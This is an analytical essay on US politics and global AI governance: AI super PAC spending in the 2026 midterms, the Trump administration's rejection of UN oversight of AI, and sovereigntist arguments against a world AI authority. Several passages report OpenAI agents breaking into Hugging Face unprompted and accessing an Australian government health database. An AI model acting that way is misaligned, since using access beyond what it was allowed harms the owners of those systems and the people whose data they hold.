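Andreessen and Horowitz announced in 2024 that their firm, a16z, would support politicians who help startups, or "Little Tech", and oppose those who do not, whatever their party. In August 2025 this approach led to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates). According to The Argument, its founders modelled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that a16z had also funded and that ran advertisements against candidates who opposed crypto.

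Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that the super PAC network Leading the Future started with around $100 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each. The network favors light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and favors stronger safeguards. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million on the 2026 congressional elections, most of it before November.

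Leading the Future's largest fight was a June primary for a Democratic seat in New York City. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Leading the Future's spending may have helped defeat Bores, but Fortune (2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, then pledged to pursue the same AI regulation agenda. Afterwards, a co-founder of Leading the Future described its goal as a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), which is much milder language than the manifesto's.

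In the autumn the AI groups mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs on both sides had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race was on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Stan put that spending at $4.8 million, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, at nearly $4.1 million. In North Carolina the network had spent $509,000 to help the Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary, and she also lost in November.

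These losses are weak evidence of what voters think about AI regulation, because Democrats won both houses of Congress and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including some backed by Public First. Voters showed a much clearer dislike of data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought this anger helped the Democrats.

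Wins are also a poor measure of influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how a super PAC can inflate its record by giving small sums to candidates who are sure to win. Fairshake claimed success in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Super PACs can also have influence without winning many races, if politicians avoid a subject for fear of being attacked. Politicians are probably less afraid after November, though Leading the Future still had just over $20 million left.

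The network campaigned on domestic law, not the UN. Its success would still matter for global rules, because the United States can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

### Does it matter that investors profit?

Critics point out that Andreessen's opinions suit his business. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda Is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* argued that a16z's investments could lose a lot of value if the government protected consumers properly. Jacobs noted that Andreessen accuses others of taking money to attack AI, although he gets richer as AI succeeds.

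An argument is not wrong just because the person making it stands to benefit. If compliance costs favour large firms, they do so regardless of who points it out. Andreessen accepts this principle, writing that it is not enough to identify people and impugn their motives. The same principle applies to the AI safety researchers whom he dismisses because of who pays them.

Andreessen's financial interest is a good reason to check which of his firm's demands follow from its argument. He and Horowitz complain that regulators stop big companies from buying startups. Those purchases pay investors well, but they also remove the small competitors that the two men say the economy needs. Their firm, a16z, could answer that people found more startups when they can hope to sell them, which may be true but is a different argument. In 2023 Andreessen wrote that startups should receive no government assistance,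 but two years later a16z asked for a federal institute to provide them with computing power and data.

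## The Trump administration's position, 2025 to 2026

The Trump administration makes several of Andreessen's arguments and has the power to act on them. It can vote against UN resolutions, veto binding decisions in the Security Council and set the rules for the companies that build most of the leading models. Early in 2025, its main aims were to deregulate AI at home and stop other governments from regulating American companies. It began to reject global governance outright in September 2025, a month after the General Assembly created the two UN bodies on AI.

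### From deregulation to outright rejection

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy. He also ordered a review of what officials had done under Biden's order, and a new action plan within 180 days. The order does not mention the UN, but a government that wants to dominate has little reason to accept international limits on the leading country, and Trump's officials soon reached that conclusion.

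Vice President JD Vance presented the policy at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and complained about European rules that burden American companies. He also suggested that when a very large company asks for safety regulation, governments should consider whether it would help the public or the company, which is Andreessen's point about bootleggers. The United States then refused to sign the summit's statement, which called for AI to be open, inclusive and ethical. About 60 countries signed it, including China. Britain also refused, but for a nearly opposite reason, since its government thought the statement was too vague about global governance and too weak on national security.

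The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, argued that the UN, the OECD, the G7 and other bodies had too often promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. It also said that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. At that point the administration still planned to work within these bodies, where American diplomats would argue for approaches to AI governance that favour innovation and reflect American values.

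Two months later Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. American diplomats repeated this in October to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. In the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), they called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and added that AI governance must respect national sovereignty.

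The administration first voted on this position in February 2026, when the United States opposed the appointment of the scientific panel's 40 members. The General Assembly had created the panel by consensus. It approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and America's European allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel can only summarise research, so the objection was to the UN taking up the subject at all.

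Kratsios gave his speech in New Delhi a week later. In September 2026 Trump repeated the message at the General Assembly, where he spoke of a "globalist scheme". He said he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that whoever wins super intelligence wins, and he claimed a large lead over China. The White House had not published a transcript when *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) compared reporters' versions of the speech, which differed in places.

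### The argument in New Delhi

Kratsios gave the fullest account of the administration's reasoning in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that AI benefits people only once they use it, and that Americans hold back because they do not trust the technology and companies cannot predict the rules. He therefore supported some regulation, asking for a national framework that protects children, workers and intellectual property and prevents censorship, and for updates to the existing rules in each sector.

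He added that AI governance "must be local" because rules have to serve the needs of particular people. This is persuasive for most of the issues he listed, such as copyright and censorship, because countries disagree about them and no world body is likely to settle those disagreements well. The argument is much weaker for harm that starts in one country and affects another. The NYU Center on International Cooperation noted that on the day the Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Australia's domestic rules, however strict, would not give it inspectors inside American laboratories.

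In practice, the administration treats "local" as meaning national. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, although California's legislators are closer to Californians than Congress is. The administration argues that companies need one predictable set of rules, but that is also a reason to want a global rulebook, as it is in a16z's version of the argument.

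Kratsios also argued that fear leads to central control. He said that risk-focused obsessions, with climate or equity for example, become excuses for bureaucratic management. He did not spell out the mechanism, but it presumably works like this:

1. Officials warn of a disaster and receive the authority to prevent it.
2. Nobody can prove that a disaster which has not happened will never happen, so the authority has no natural end.
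3. Officials get the blame for accidents but little credit for benefits, so they write rules for the worst case.
4. The technology stalls, and people never see what they lost.

His example was nuclear power, which he called a foundation for abundance that the world abandoned for decades. The first three steps would happen whether or not the warning was true, so they are no help in deciding which warnings to ignore, although officials do face these incentives and governments do hold on to emergency powers. At the Security Council in September 2026, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, drew the opposite lesson from nuclear history. He said the world had to regulate AI, as it had the atom, to make the most of it and avoid the worst, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

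The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, made a similar argument about trust in November. He said people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Kratsios largely agrees, and said in New Delhi that policies to safeguard the public interest are necessary to earn the public's trust in AI. He and Guterres disagree about who should write those policies.

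His most serious charge was that people who centralise control in the name of safety increase the danger that someone will use AI for tyranny. An unelected body that could decide who may train the most capable models would hold great power over everyone else. At the UN in September, Trump told the organisation to stop imposing the agenda of "globalist bureaucrats who nobody ever elected", as The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) reported.

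National governments can abuse control over AI too. In September 2026 Trump posted that his administration had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and he singled out Amodei by name (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The administration could answer that American voters and courts can restrain a president, which is a real difference from a world regulator. But that is little comfort to foreigners, who have no vote in American elections. By Kratsios's count, more than three quarters of the billion users of the leading American platforms are outside the United States.

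In the Security Council debate where Kratsios first rejected global governance, Bengio urged governments not to cede their national sovereignty to AI companies or the models they deploy, according to the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*. Kratsios treats the UN as the main danger to a country's independence, but a country that depends on a few foreign companies for its AI may face a more immediate danger from them.

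Kratsios's last complaint was that a focus on safety protects incumbents and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Research on compliance costs gives some support to the claim about incumbents, though less for frontier AI than for websites. But that claim fits awkwardly with his celebration, in the same speech, of the nearly $700 billion that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026, and with his promotion of a programme to export American AI. His own account also weakens the claim about developing countries. He named two barriers that hold them back more than rich countries, a lack of finance and a lack of technical skill. Neither is a safety rule, and the UN's defenders want the organisation to help with both.

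He therefore concluded that international efforts on AI are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Some are, but governments also make agreements that fall between the two, in which each accepts a limit because the others do, and each can verify that the others comply and can withdraw. The United States has signed many of these.

### Does the administration deny the risk?

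Officials who dismiss the danger could mean that AI cannot cause a catastrophe, that it might but probably won't, or that it might but pausing and global rules would make matters worse. Members of the administration have made remarks that fit all three views. Only someone who holds one of the first two has to change policy if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

Trump has come closest to denying outright that AI poses an existential threat. After Amodei published an essay in September 2026 asking AI companies to slow down, Trump called the threat a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ, as Roytburg reported. At the UN later that month, Trump said the people who now say AI will kill everyone are the same ones who said global warming would do so within 12 years.

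*Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) traces the 12-year figure to a 2018 UN report. The report estimated that warming could pass 1.5 degrees Celsius in about that time, and it did not predict that everyone would die. Trump also said that the planet had been cooling, but it had warmed by about 0.45 degrees Celsius in the previous 12 years. The people giving the warnings also differ, since many of the loudest warnings about AI in September came from the heads of AI companies. Even if Trump had been right about the climate warnings, false alarms about one subject are weak evidence about another, and the UN panel's brief on Hugging Face describes an incident that has already happened.

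The comparison with climate policy is stronger as an argument about treaties. In his 2025 speech to the UN, Trump complained that green energy policies shift industry away from the developed countries that follow the rules, according to dwkcommentaries' *President Trump Addresses the United Nations*. He has twice withdrawn the United States from the Paris climate agreement. The parallel worry about AI is that a global agreement would slow down the countries that keep it while the industry moves to those that don't. Trump did not make this argument about AI, but unlike the one he gave, it does not require the risk to be a hoax.

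He sounded different in the 2025 speech, saying that AI could be one of the great things ever but "can be dangerous". UNN's *Trump called on all countries to stop developing biological weapons* reported that he said AI could be a huge threat if nobody paid it proper attention. He also announced that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, and said he hoped the UN would play "a constructive role".

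Trump proposed using AI, with help from the UN, to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. This was ambitious for a treaty that has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors, partly because the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001. The Washington Times (2025) noted that he gave few details. The Straits Times did not list the idea among the main points of his 2026 speech.

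Even in his 2026 speech, Trump said that every major technology brings challenges and that super intelligence was no exception, according to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). He also said that "we have to be careful", as Kovac (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. He promised to watch the technology closely and said that American law enforcement agencies would rein in the industry if necessary.

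The administration treats some dangers of AI as serious in its written policy. The Action Plan says that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. It calls for the government to test frontier models for these risks, fund research on controlling AI systems, and require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. In 2026 the administration went further with its request that companies submit new models for review before release and its incident channel with China. Roytburg reported that the administration had also stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos.

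Most of this record makes sense if the administration accepts that people can do terrible things with AI but doubts that AI will do them by itself. It would then support a system to catch people making biological weapons, but dismiss warnings that AI agents will escape human control as science fiction. This distinction has been harder to defend since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

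Kratsios's wording has shifted as well. In 2025 he called existential risk an ideological fixation, and in February 2026 he spoke of "speculative risks". In September 2026, two months after the break-in, he told the Security Council that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build new global governance, ABC News reported. That position is compatible with thinking the worries are justified. He may have changed his mind, or he may only have been tactful, since the head of Hugging Face was one of the invited speakers.

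A social media post is weak evidence of a settled doctrine, and Trump's remarks may depend on whom he is annoyed with. His "hoax" post attacked Amodei, while his "can be dangerous" remark accompanied an initiative of his own. The best summary is that the administration treats misuse as a real problem for national governments, mostly dismisses loss of control, and would reject a global authority in either case. Evidence about the danger could therefore change its domestic policy without changing its vote at the UN.

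Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that Trump and Guterres had both oversimplified, Trump by treating the risk as a "nonissue" and Guterres by making it sound like a science-fiction film. He thought the useful debate was about which mechanisms would give people control over powerful autonomous systems. Kratsios proposes sector rules and national law for ordinary uses of AI, but he has not explained how national law would deal with another country's runaway agents.

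### Agreements that Washington will sign

The United States endorsed the summit's declaration the day after Kratsios spoke in New Delhi, which few people had expected. Common Dreams had reported that the United States would apparently not be among the signatories, and the Indian government hoped for more than 80. Kratsios had also told his audience that putting their own people first did not mean joining purely symbolic international efforts, a description that fits the declaration because it has no legal force.

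The declaration required Washington to give up nothing, though. It leaves out frontier AI, where an international commitment could most constrain American companies. Kratsios welcomed the summits' move away from safety, though he suspected the change was mostly cosmetic. The administration also wanted to sell American AI to India, the host. In his speech, Kratsios reminded the Indians that Trump had repealed a Biden rule restricting their access to it, and he invited them to buy more. Refusing the declaration would probably have harmed American sales more than accepting it could harm American sovereignty.

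The administration also makes agreements with smaller groups. In June 2026, at a summit of Pax Silica, its group of AI supply-chain partners, it presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity that favours light regulation. Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, said that more than 20 countries supported the initiative, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In the same speech he dismissed the "myth of AI global governance" through the UN and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China has proposed. Three months later Trump agreed to the incident channel with Xi.

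These choices are consistent if the administration objects to standing bodies that claim authority over their members, but not to promises between governments. The United States can choose its partner, negotiate the terms and withdraw when it makes a two-country deal. It has only one vote in the General Assembly, where it lost in February by 115 votes.

This preference reflects power as well as principle. The strongest country gets better terms by bargaining with others one at a time, while weaker countries usually do better in a group. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that countries should not form a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology or make others take sides. He did not name the United States. He was also promoting China's interests, since he went on to recommend open-source models, which is China's approach. Still, a small state that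 took Kratsios's advice about self-determination seriously might conclude that it needed the UN more, since it has little to bargain with alone.

The United States still supports some global regimes. In the October 2025 statement where they called UN control of AI counterproductive, American diplomats also urged all countries to strengthen the global regime against the spread of nuclear weapons and hold violators to account. Officials could argue that limits on AI would do far more economic damage, because AI has thousands of uses and a nuclear weapon has one. The nuclear regime also recognises the United States as one of five lawful nuclear powers, while a limit on frontier AI would fall hardest on American companies. Both reasons probably help explain why Washington treats the two technologies differently. The first suggests that a narrow treaty against AI-designed biological weapons, like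 the one Amodei proposed, should be acceptable to Washington.

### The UN's reply, and whether Washington is isolated

Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy on digital technology, has replied to American criticism by saying that the UN's AI bodies are not regulators. He is right about the existing bodies, so although American delegates object to the UN dictating AI policy, it does not have the power to do so.

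But Kratsios warned about drift, and some people do want the UN to have more power. At the Security Council in September, Barrot urged countries to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, as 尚 and 谭 reported. In November, Guterres openly described roughly the path that Kratsios fears. He asked governments to use the panel and the dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems and to work towards a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight".

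The United States could stop this process at several points, however, since the Senate could block American membership of a treaty and the government could veto a binding Security Council decision. The scientific panel is therefore an odd thing to oppose, especially as its reports would also be useful to American officials.

Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, described the White House and its allies as isolated in insisting that AI development must accelerate without government ground rules, and found that even Xi sounded different. There is a lot of evidence for this view. Before the General Assembly, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. At the Security Council, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with AI companies' own warnings that they could not prevent disaster alone.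 China, unlike the United States, does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

Gold's judgement is about ground rules, and more governments agree with Washington on who should enforce them. Like the United States, China did not sign the call for binding measures, and Russia also wants controls to stay national. Most governments are willing to support a UN that discusses AI, but far fewer have offered to let it inspect their laboratories.

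The isolation also harms the United States less than it would harm most countries. Countries that want binding rules know that an agreement on frontier AI without the United States would leave out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

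## The sovereignty objection

The sovereignty objection holds that authority over a people belongs to its own state, so a world body should not have that authority even if it would govern well. Kratsios made a version of this objection when he said that AI governance must be local. American conservatives had developed it in detail by about 2000, during disputes over war crimes, human rights and nuclear testing.

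### Four meanings of one word

The political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, separated four things that people call sovereignty:

- Interdependence sovereignty is a state's ability to control what crosses its borders.
- Domestic sovereignty is a government's authority inside its territory and its ability to make people comply.
- Vattelian sovereignty, which he named after an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist, means that no outside body has authority inside the state.
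- International legal sovereignty means that other states recognise a country as an equal that can make treaties.

A country can have some kinds of sovereignty without others. In the late 1990s Somalia could not police its borders, but no foreign power ran it. The Soviet satellites in eastern Europe had full legal recognition while Moscow shaped their governments.

AI bodies would affect these kinds of sovereignty differently:

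| Body or proposal | Outside authority inside the state (Vattelian) | Freedom to refuse (international legal) | Control over what crosses the border (interdependence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue | None | Complete, since they impose nothing | Unchanged |
| A treaty with fixed limits on training, on which states report their own compliance | Little. The state has made a promise, but no foreign official gives orders | Complete, unless stronger states coerce it | Better, if others comply |
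| An inspectorate that can restrict deployment | A lot | Complete when the state joins, perhaps less later | Better, if inspections work |
| A binding Security Council decision | A lot | Only the five permanent members have a veto | Better, if states obey |

An inspectorate could weaken or strengthen domestic sovereignty. It would take some decisions away from the national legislature, but it might also help a weak government control companies that it could not control alone.

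Sovereigntists mostly care about Vattelian sovereignty, a state's freedom from outside authority, while supporters of global rules tend to worry about interdependence sovereignty, its control over what crosses its borders. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database, no foreign body had acquired authority over Australia, but the country had failed to control what crossed its border. A country that accepted an international inspectorate would give up some Vattelian sovereignty to regain some of that control. A sovereigntist may reasonably refuse that trade, because voters can at least replace a government that fails to protect them.

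Krasner also showed that states were never as independent as the theory implies. For example, foreign bondholders' committees regulated the finances of some Balkan states in the nineteenth century, and the International Monetary Fund attaches policy conditions to its loans. Global AI rules would therefore not be the first outside limit on states' independence. But the objection could still be right, since a principle can be good even if states often break it.

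### The American sovereigntists

In *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?* (2000), John Bolton, later Trump's national security adviser, divided Americans into "Globalists", a small group of academics, activists and officials, and "Americanists", nearly everyone else. He complained that Globalists move questions that voters have settled to courts, treaty bodies and conferences. His main example was the death penalty, which Americans had argued about for decades and kept. A UN investigator still visited, criticised the practice and recommended human rights training for American judges. Bolton was much less hostile to traditional trade agreements between governments.

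Jeremy Rabkin, then a professor of government at Cornell, argued in *Recalling the Case for Sovereignty* (2005) that governments may use physical force, and that the first purpose of sovereignty is to bring that force under constitutional control. He thought the phrase "global governance" avoided the question of who would ultimately compel anyone to obey.

In *The New Sovereigntists* (2000), the law professor Peter Spiro accused this group of wanting international law "a la carte", which let them avoid debating each treaty on its merits. He predicted that they would lose because foreign consumers and investors would punish American companies and states until the country complied. He noted that a campaign against French wine had helped push President Chirac to back down after France tested nuclear weapons in 1995.

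His prediction has a mixed record. He expected the United States to stop executing people for crimes they committed as children, and the Supreme Court ended the practice in 2005. But the country has still not joined the landmine treaty or the International Criminal Court, and it is the only UN member outside the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Rabkin argued that other countries would adapt to American preferences because they wanted access to American markets. That looks like the better forecast for AI, since foreign governments that dislike Washington's policy still want American models and chips.

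### Peoples who want different things

In a later lecture, *The Meaning of Sovereignty*, Rabkin (2007) accepted that rules between nations exist and matter. But countries disagree about how to apply them, as they did in 2003, when the Security Council agreed that Iraq had broken its obligations but not that anyone should invade. Nearly every government could likewise agree that AI should be safe and then disagree about whether a particular model is safe. Rabkin compared borders to property lines, which let neighbours with different tastes live in peace because each decides for his own land.

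There is evidence that these differences last. Drezner pointed out in *The Persistent Power of the State in the Global Economy* that American and European rules on genetically modified food stayed far apart despite heavy trade, and that countries' rules on data privacy had converged little. Countries' rules on everyday uses of AI will probably stay different too.

Vague treaties strengthen this objection. The law professor Jack Goldsmith asked whether a treaty's ban on discrimination by "status" might one day cover weight or beauty. Spiro replied that the US Constitution also contains vague guarantees, such as due process, which the Supreme Court later made precise. But American politicians choose those judges, and Americans can amend their Constitution if they dislike their rulings. Specific drafting is a better answer, because a ban on using AI to design pathogens leaves much less to interpret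 than a duty to prevent harm.

The comparison with property also works against the sovereigntist, because a landowner may not poison the farm next door. In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a Canadian metal works damaged farmland in Washington State. The arbitrators ruled in 1941 that no state has the right to let fumes from its territory cause serious injury in another. A sovereigntist can accept that ruling, since both governments had agreed to arbitrate. But the smelter's owners were easy to find and could pay for the damage. An AI-designed pathogen might be hard to trace, and compensation would mean little after a catastrophe.

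The best reply to the sovereigntists is that if a laboratory's mistake could kill people abroad, those people are already subject to a decision they had no vote in, even without a world body. This doesn't show that a global institution would do better.

### Officials whom nobody can vote out

An American who dislikes a federal AI rule can vote against the politicians responsible. If an international agency made the rule, she could vote only against her own government, which would have one seat among many and might have opposed the rule. John Yoo, another law professor whom Spiro quoted, warned that new international bodies were acquiring the power to make rules without American standards of openness and accountability.

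Rabkin also argued that if the UN really controlled a country's security, citizens could not hold their own government responsible for an attack, because that government would have had no power to prevent it. An AI inspectorate would create the same problem if it approved a model that later did enormous damage, because voters would have nobody to vote out.

Bolton thought that activists made matters worse. In a democracy, he argued, groups that lose a contest for power have to accept the result for a time, but at an international conference they get a "second bite at the apple". A campaign that failed to get an AI law through Congress and then asked for it at the UN would be taking a second bite. Companies could do the same, and the heads of several addressed the Security Council in September 2026. Bolton anticipated business involvement and thought it would weaken national decisions further.

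Spiro answered that member governments tightly control international organisations. This is true of the UN's AI bodies, which the General Assembly created and can reconsider. But an inspectorate under such control could do little to a powerful member, so people who want a strong one cannot rely on this reply. *Building Global Democracy* (Slaughter, 2000) proposed that the UN host networks of national legislators, who have a better claim than activists to represent the public. That would make global bodies more open, but each country's legislators would still be a small minority, and many members do not hold free elections.

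Democracies give power to unelected officials at home, such as central bankers. They can tolerate this because the legislature can change the law that created the bank. An international agency would be easier to accept if a country could take its powers back in the same way.

### Powers that are hard to take back

Rabkin objected to giving an outside body the final right to decide when a promise between states applies and when new circumstances have ended it. He did not object to the promises themselves. Countries have for centuries signed treaties of alliance and neutrality that limit their freedom to go to war. In AI, the difference is between a treaty that bans training runs above a stated size and an agency that sets and revises the limit.

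Treaty drafters face a difficult choice between fixing limits on AI and letting an agency revise them. AI changes so quickly that a fixed limit could be out of date within a year or two, which is a good reason to allow revision. But signatories that grant a power to revise do not fully understand what they are agreeing to.

Rabkin cited the European Union as a warning. Governments founded it by treaty, and its court then asserted that European law overrides national constitutions. He also cited the UN Human Rights Committee, which claimed that a country could be bound even by parts of a treaty it had expressly declined to accept. American officials disputed that claim, and nobody could enforce it. The two examples suggest that those who interpret an international body's treaty will often try to expand its powers, but succeed mainly where national courts go along with them.

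Countries can also leave, as Britain left the European Union in 2020. Leaving took years of negotiation and, according to most economists, made Britain somewhat poorer. It was slow and costly because the British economy was so closely connected to the rest of the Union. A country that left a treaty on AI training would have less to undo, since it would still have its chips and engineers and could start training again.

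A right of withdrawal answers much of the sovereigntist's worry, but it weakens the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Supporters of AI limits would want to delay or penalize withdrawal, which is what sovereigntists fear.

### What constitutions allow

American courts treat a ratified treaty as equal to a federal statute, and the Supreme Court has held that treaties must be consistent with the Constitution. Rabkin concluded that no president could use an international agreement to deprive Americans of rights such as trial by jury.

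Sovereigntists applied this reasoning to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows international inspectors into private factories. According to Spiro, Yoo argued that the convention violated the Constitution's rules on who may appoint executive officers, and the former judge Robert Bork argued that it violated the ban on unreasonable searches. Lawyers could make both arguments about foreign inspectors in an American AI laboratory.

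The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 despite objections that its inspections would be unconstitutional. Congress then passed a law requiring officials to get a warrant if a factory's owner refuses to let inspectors in. The objection changed how inspections work without preventing them, and an AI treaty could adopt the same procedure. An international agency that could order an American company to delete a model, with no appeal to an American court, would face a much harder legal fight. Drafters could avoid that fight by having the national regulator issue the order.

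*The threat from Europe* (Moravcsik, 2006), a hostile review of a book by Rabkin, argued that Rabkin's case rests on a libertarian idea of the U.S. Constitution rather than on the Constitution itself. Other countries' constitutions also set different limits; Germany's, for example, expressly lets parliament transfer sovereign powers to international institutions. The constitutional argument can therefore shape the terms on which the United States joins an AI body, but it gives most other countries no reason to stay out.

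### Is signing a treaty a loss of sovereignty?

In 1921 German officials stopped a steamship, the *Wimbledon*, from entering the Kiel Canal because it was carrying munitions to Poland, which had been at war with Soviet Russia. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to ships of all countries at peace with it. Germany argued that neutrality was so essential to its sovereignty that it could not have given up the right in advance. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, rejected this argument. It held that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by promising to do something, because the right to make such promises is part of being sovereign.

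By this reasoning, a government that signed an AI treaty would be exercising its sovereignty. The case is an awkward precedent, though, because the victors of the First World War had imposed the Treaty of Versailles on Germany. Krasner distinguished contracts, in which each ruler accepts a limit because the others do, from coercion, in which a stronger state makes a weaker one worse off. If the US and China agreed to limit AI training, the limit could be a contract between them and coercion for all other countries.

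The *Wimbledon* judgment also does not refute Rabkin's objection, since he accepts that states may bind themselves. The canal treaty had clear terms, and Germany had not agreed to let anyone keep rewriting them.

Chayes and Chayes, two American legal scholars, argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that sovereignty now consists in being a recognised participant in world affairs, which requires good standing in the organisations that manage them. On this view, a state that stays out loses influence over rules that will affect it anyway. This is persuasive for a medium-sized country whose companies sell abroad, but less so for the United States, because any agreement on frontier AI would achieve little without American consent.

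Sovereigntists prefer deals between specific states, and such deals can be very intrusive. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored a factory in Utah for 13 years while Americans monitored one in Russia. No world body was involved, and either side could leave on six months' notice, as the United States did in 2019, when Bolton was national security adviser. Two countries could in principle inspect each other's data centres on the same terms. But such a deal binds only its parties, and it would become less useful if more countries learned to build dangerous models.

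### How other governments use the argument

Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement in 2025 because its officials found the text too vague, not because it was defending itself against outside authority. The officials agreed with much of the text and signed other statements at the summit.

China's internet policy centers on "cyber sovereignty," the doctrine that each government may control the internet in its own territory, including what people can read there. When Xi Jinping set out the doctrine at a conference in Wuzhen in 2015, he also called for all countries to take part in governing cyberspace as equals. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 likewise combined respect for national sovereignty with support for talks at the UN on an international AI institution.

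These positions are compatible because the UN is an organisation of governments. China has a veto in the Security Council, and many other members also dislike outside scrutiny of what they do at home. China supports a UN role but not every kind of control. It did not join the leaders who called for binding safety measures in September 2026.

Beijing and Bolton both want governments rather than activists to make the decisions, but Bolton's reason, that elected governments speak for their voters, does not apply to a government that holds no free elections. A defender of China's sovereignty needs a different argument, such as Rabkin's that clear borders keep the peace.

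Weaker countries have often used sovereignty as a defence against stronger ones. Krasner notes that Latin American states championed the rule against intervention in the nineteenth century, while the United States did not formally accept it until the 1930s. According to the Stimson Center, Guyana and Somalia warned of "digital colonialism" at the Security Council's AI debate in September 2025, and Algeria feared that Africa would become a "lab rat" for new technology. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reported that Sierra Leone's foreign minister compared AI with earlier technologies that had harmed Africa and asked for global frameworks. These governments see foreign companies and the states behind them as the main threat to self-rule, and UN rules as protection.

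Developing countries sought similar international rules in the 1970s and 1980s, when they wanted codes of conduct for multinational companies. The Group of 77 described technology as part of the heritage of humanity, to which every nation had a right of access. Bolton says the effort largely failed because rich countries, above all the United States under Ronald Reagan, refused to take part. In 1981 the World Health Organization adopted a code on marketing breast-milk substitutes by 118 votes to 1, with only the United States opposed. The February 2026 vote on the UN's AI panel was similar, at 117 to 2.

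Drezner gives a reason to expect a similar result for AI. He argues that weaker states can block decisions in bodies where everyone has a vote, but that powerful states then negotiate elsewhere. In 2001 developing countries won an exception to international patent rules for public health. The United States then secured stricter patent protection through trade deals with individual countries. Ann Florini, a scholar of globalisation, replied that Drezner had underrated what the campaign for the exception achieved. Drug companies dropped their lawsuit against South Africa and cut the price of AIDS medicines in many poor countries. AI companies may be open to similar pressure if they want customers in countries whose governments have little power over them.

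## Accepting the risk but distrusting a global authority

A sovereigntist can reject a world AI authority without deciding how dangerous AI is. Other opponents have weighed the danger, and some take it very seriously, but they expect a world authority to make things worse or make no difference. They fear that an authority strong enough to stop AI everywhere could become a permanent tyranny, and that it would have to watch people ever more closely as dangerous AI became cheaper to build. Some also doubt that a body of governments could act fast enough to stop dangerous AI.

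### How much danger they see

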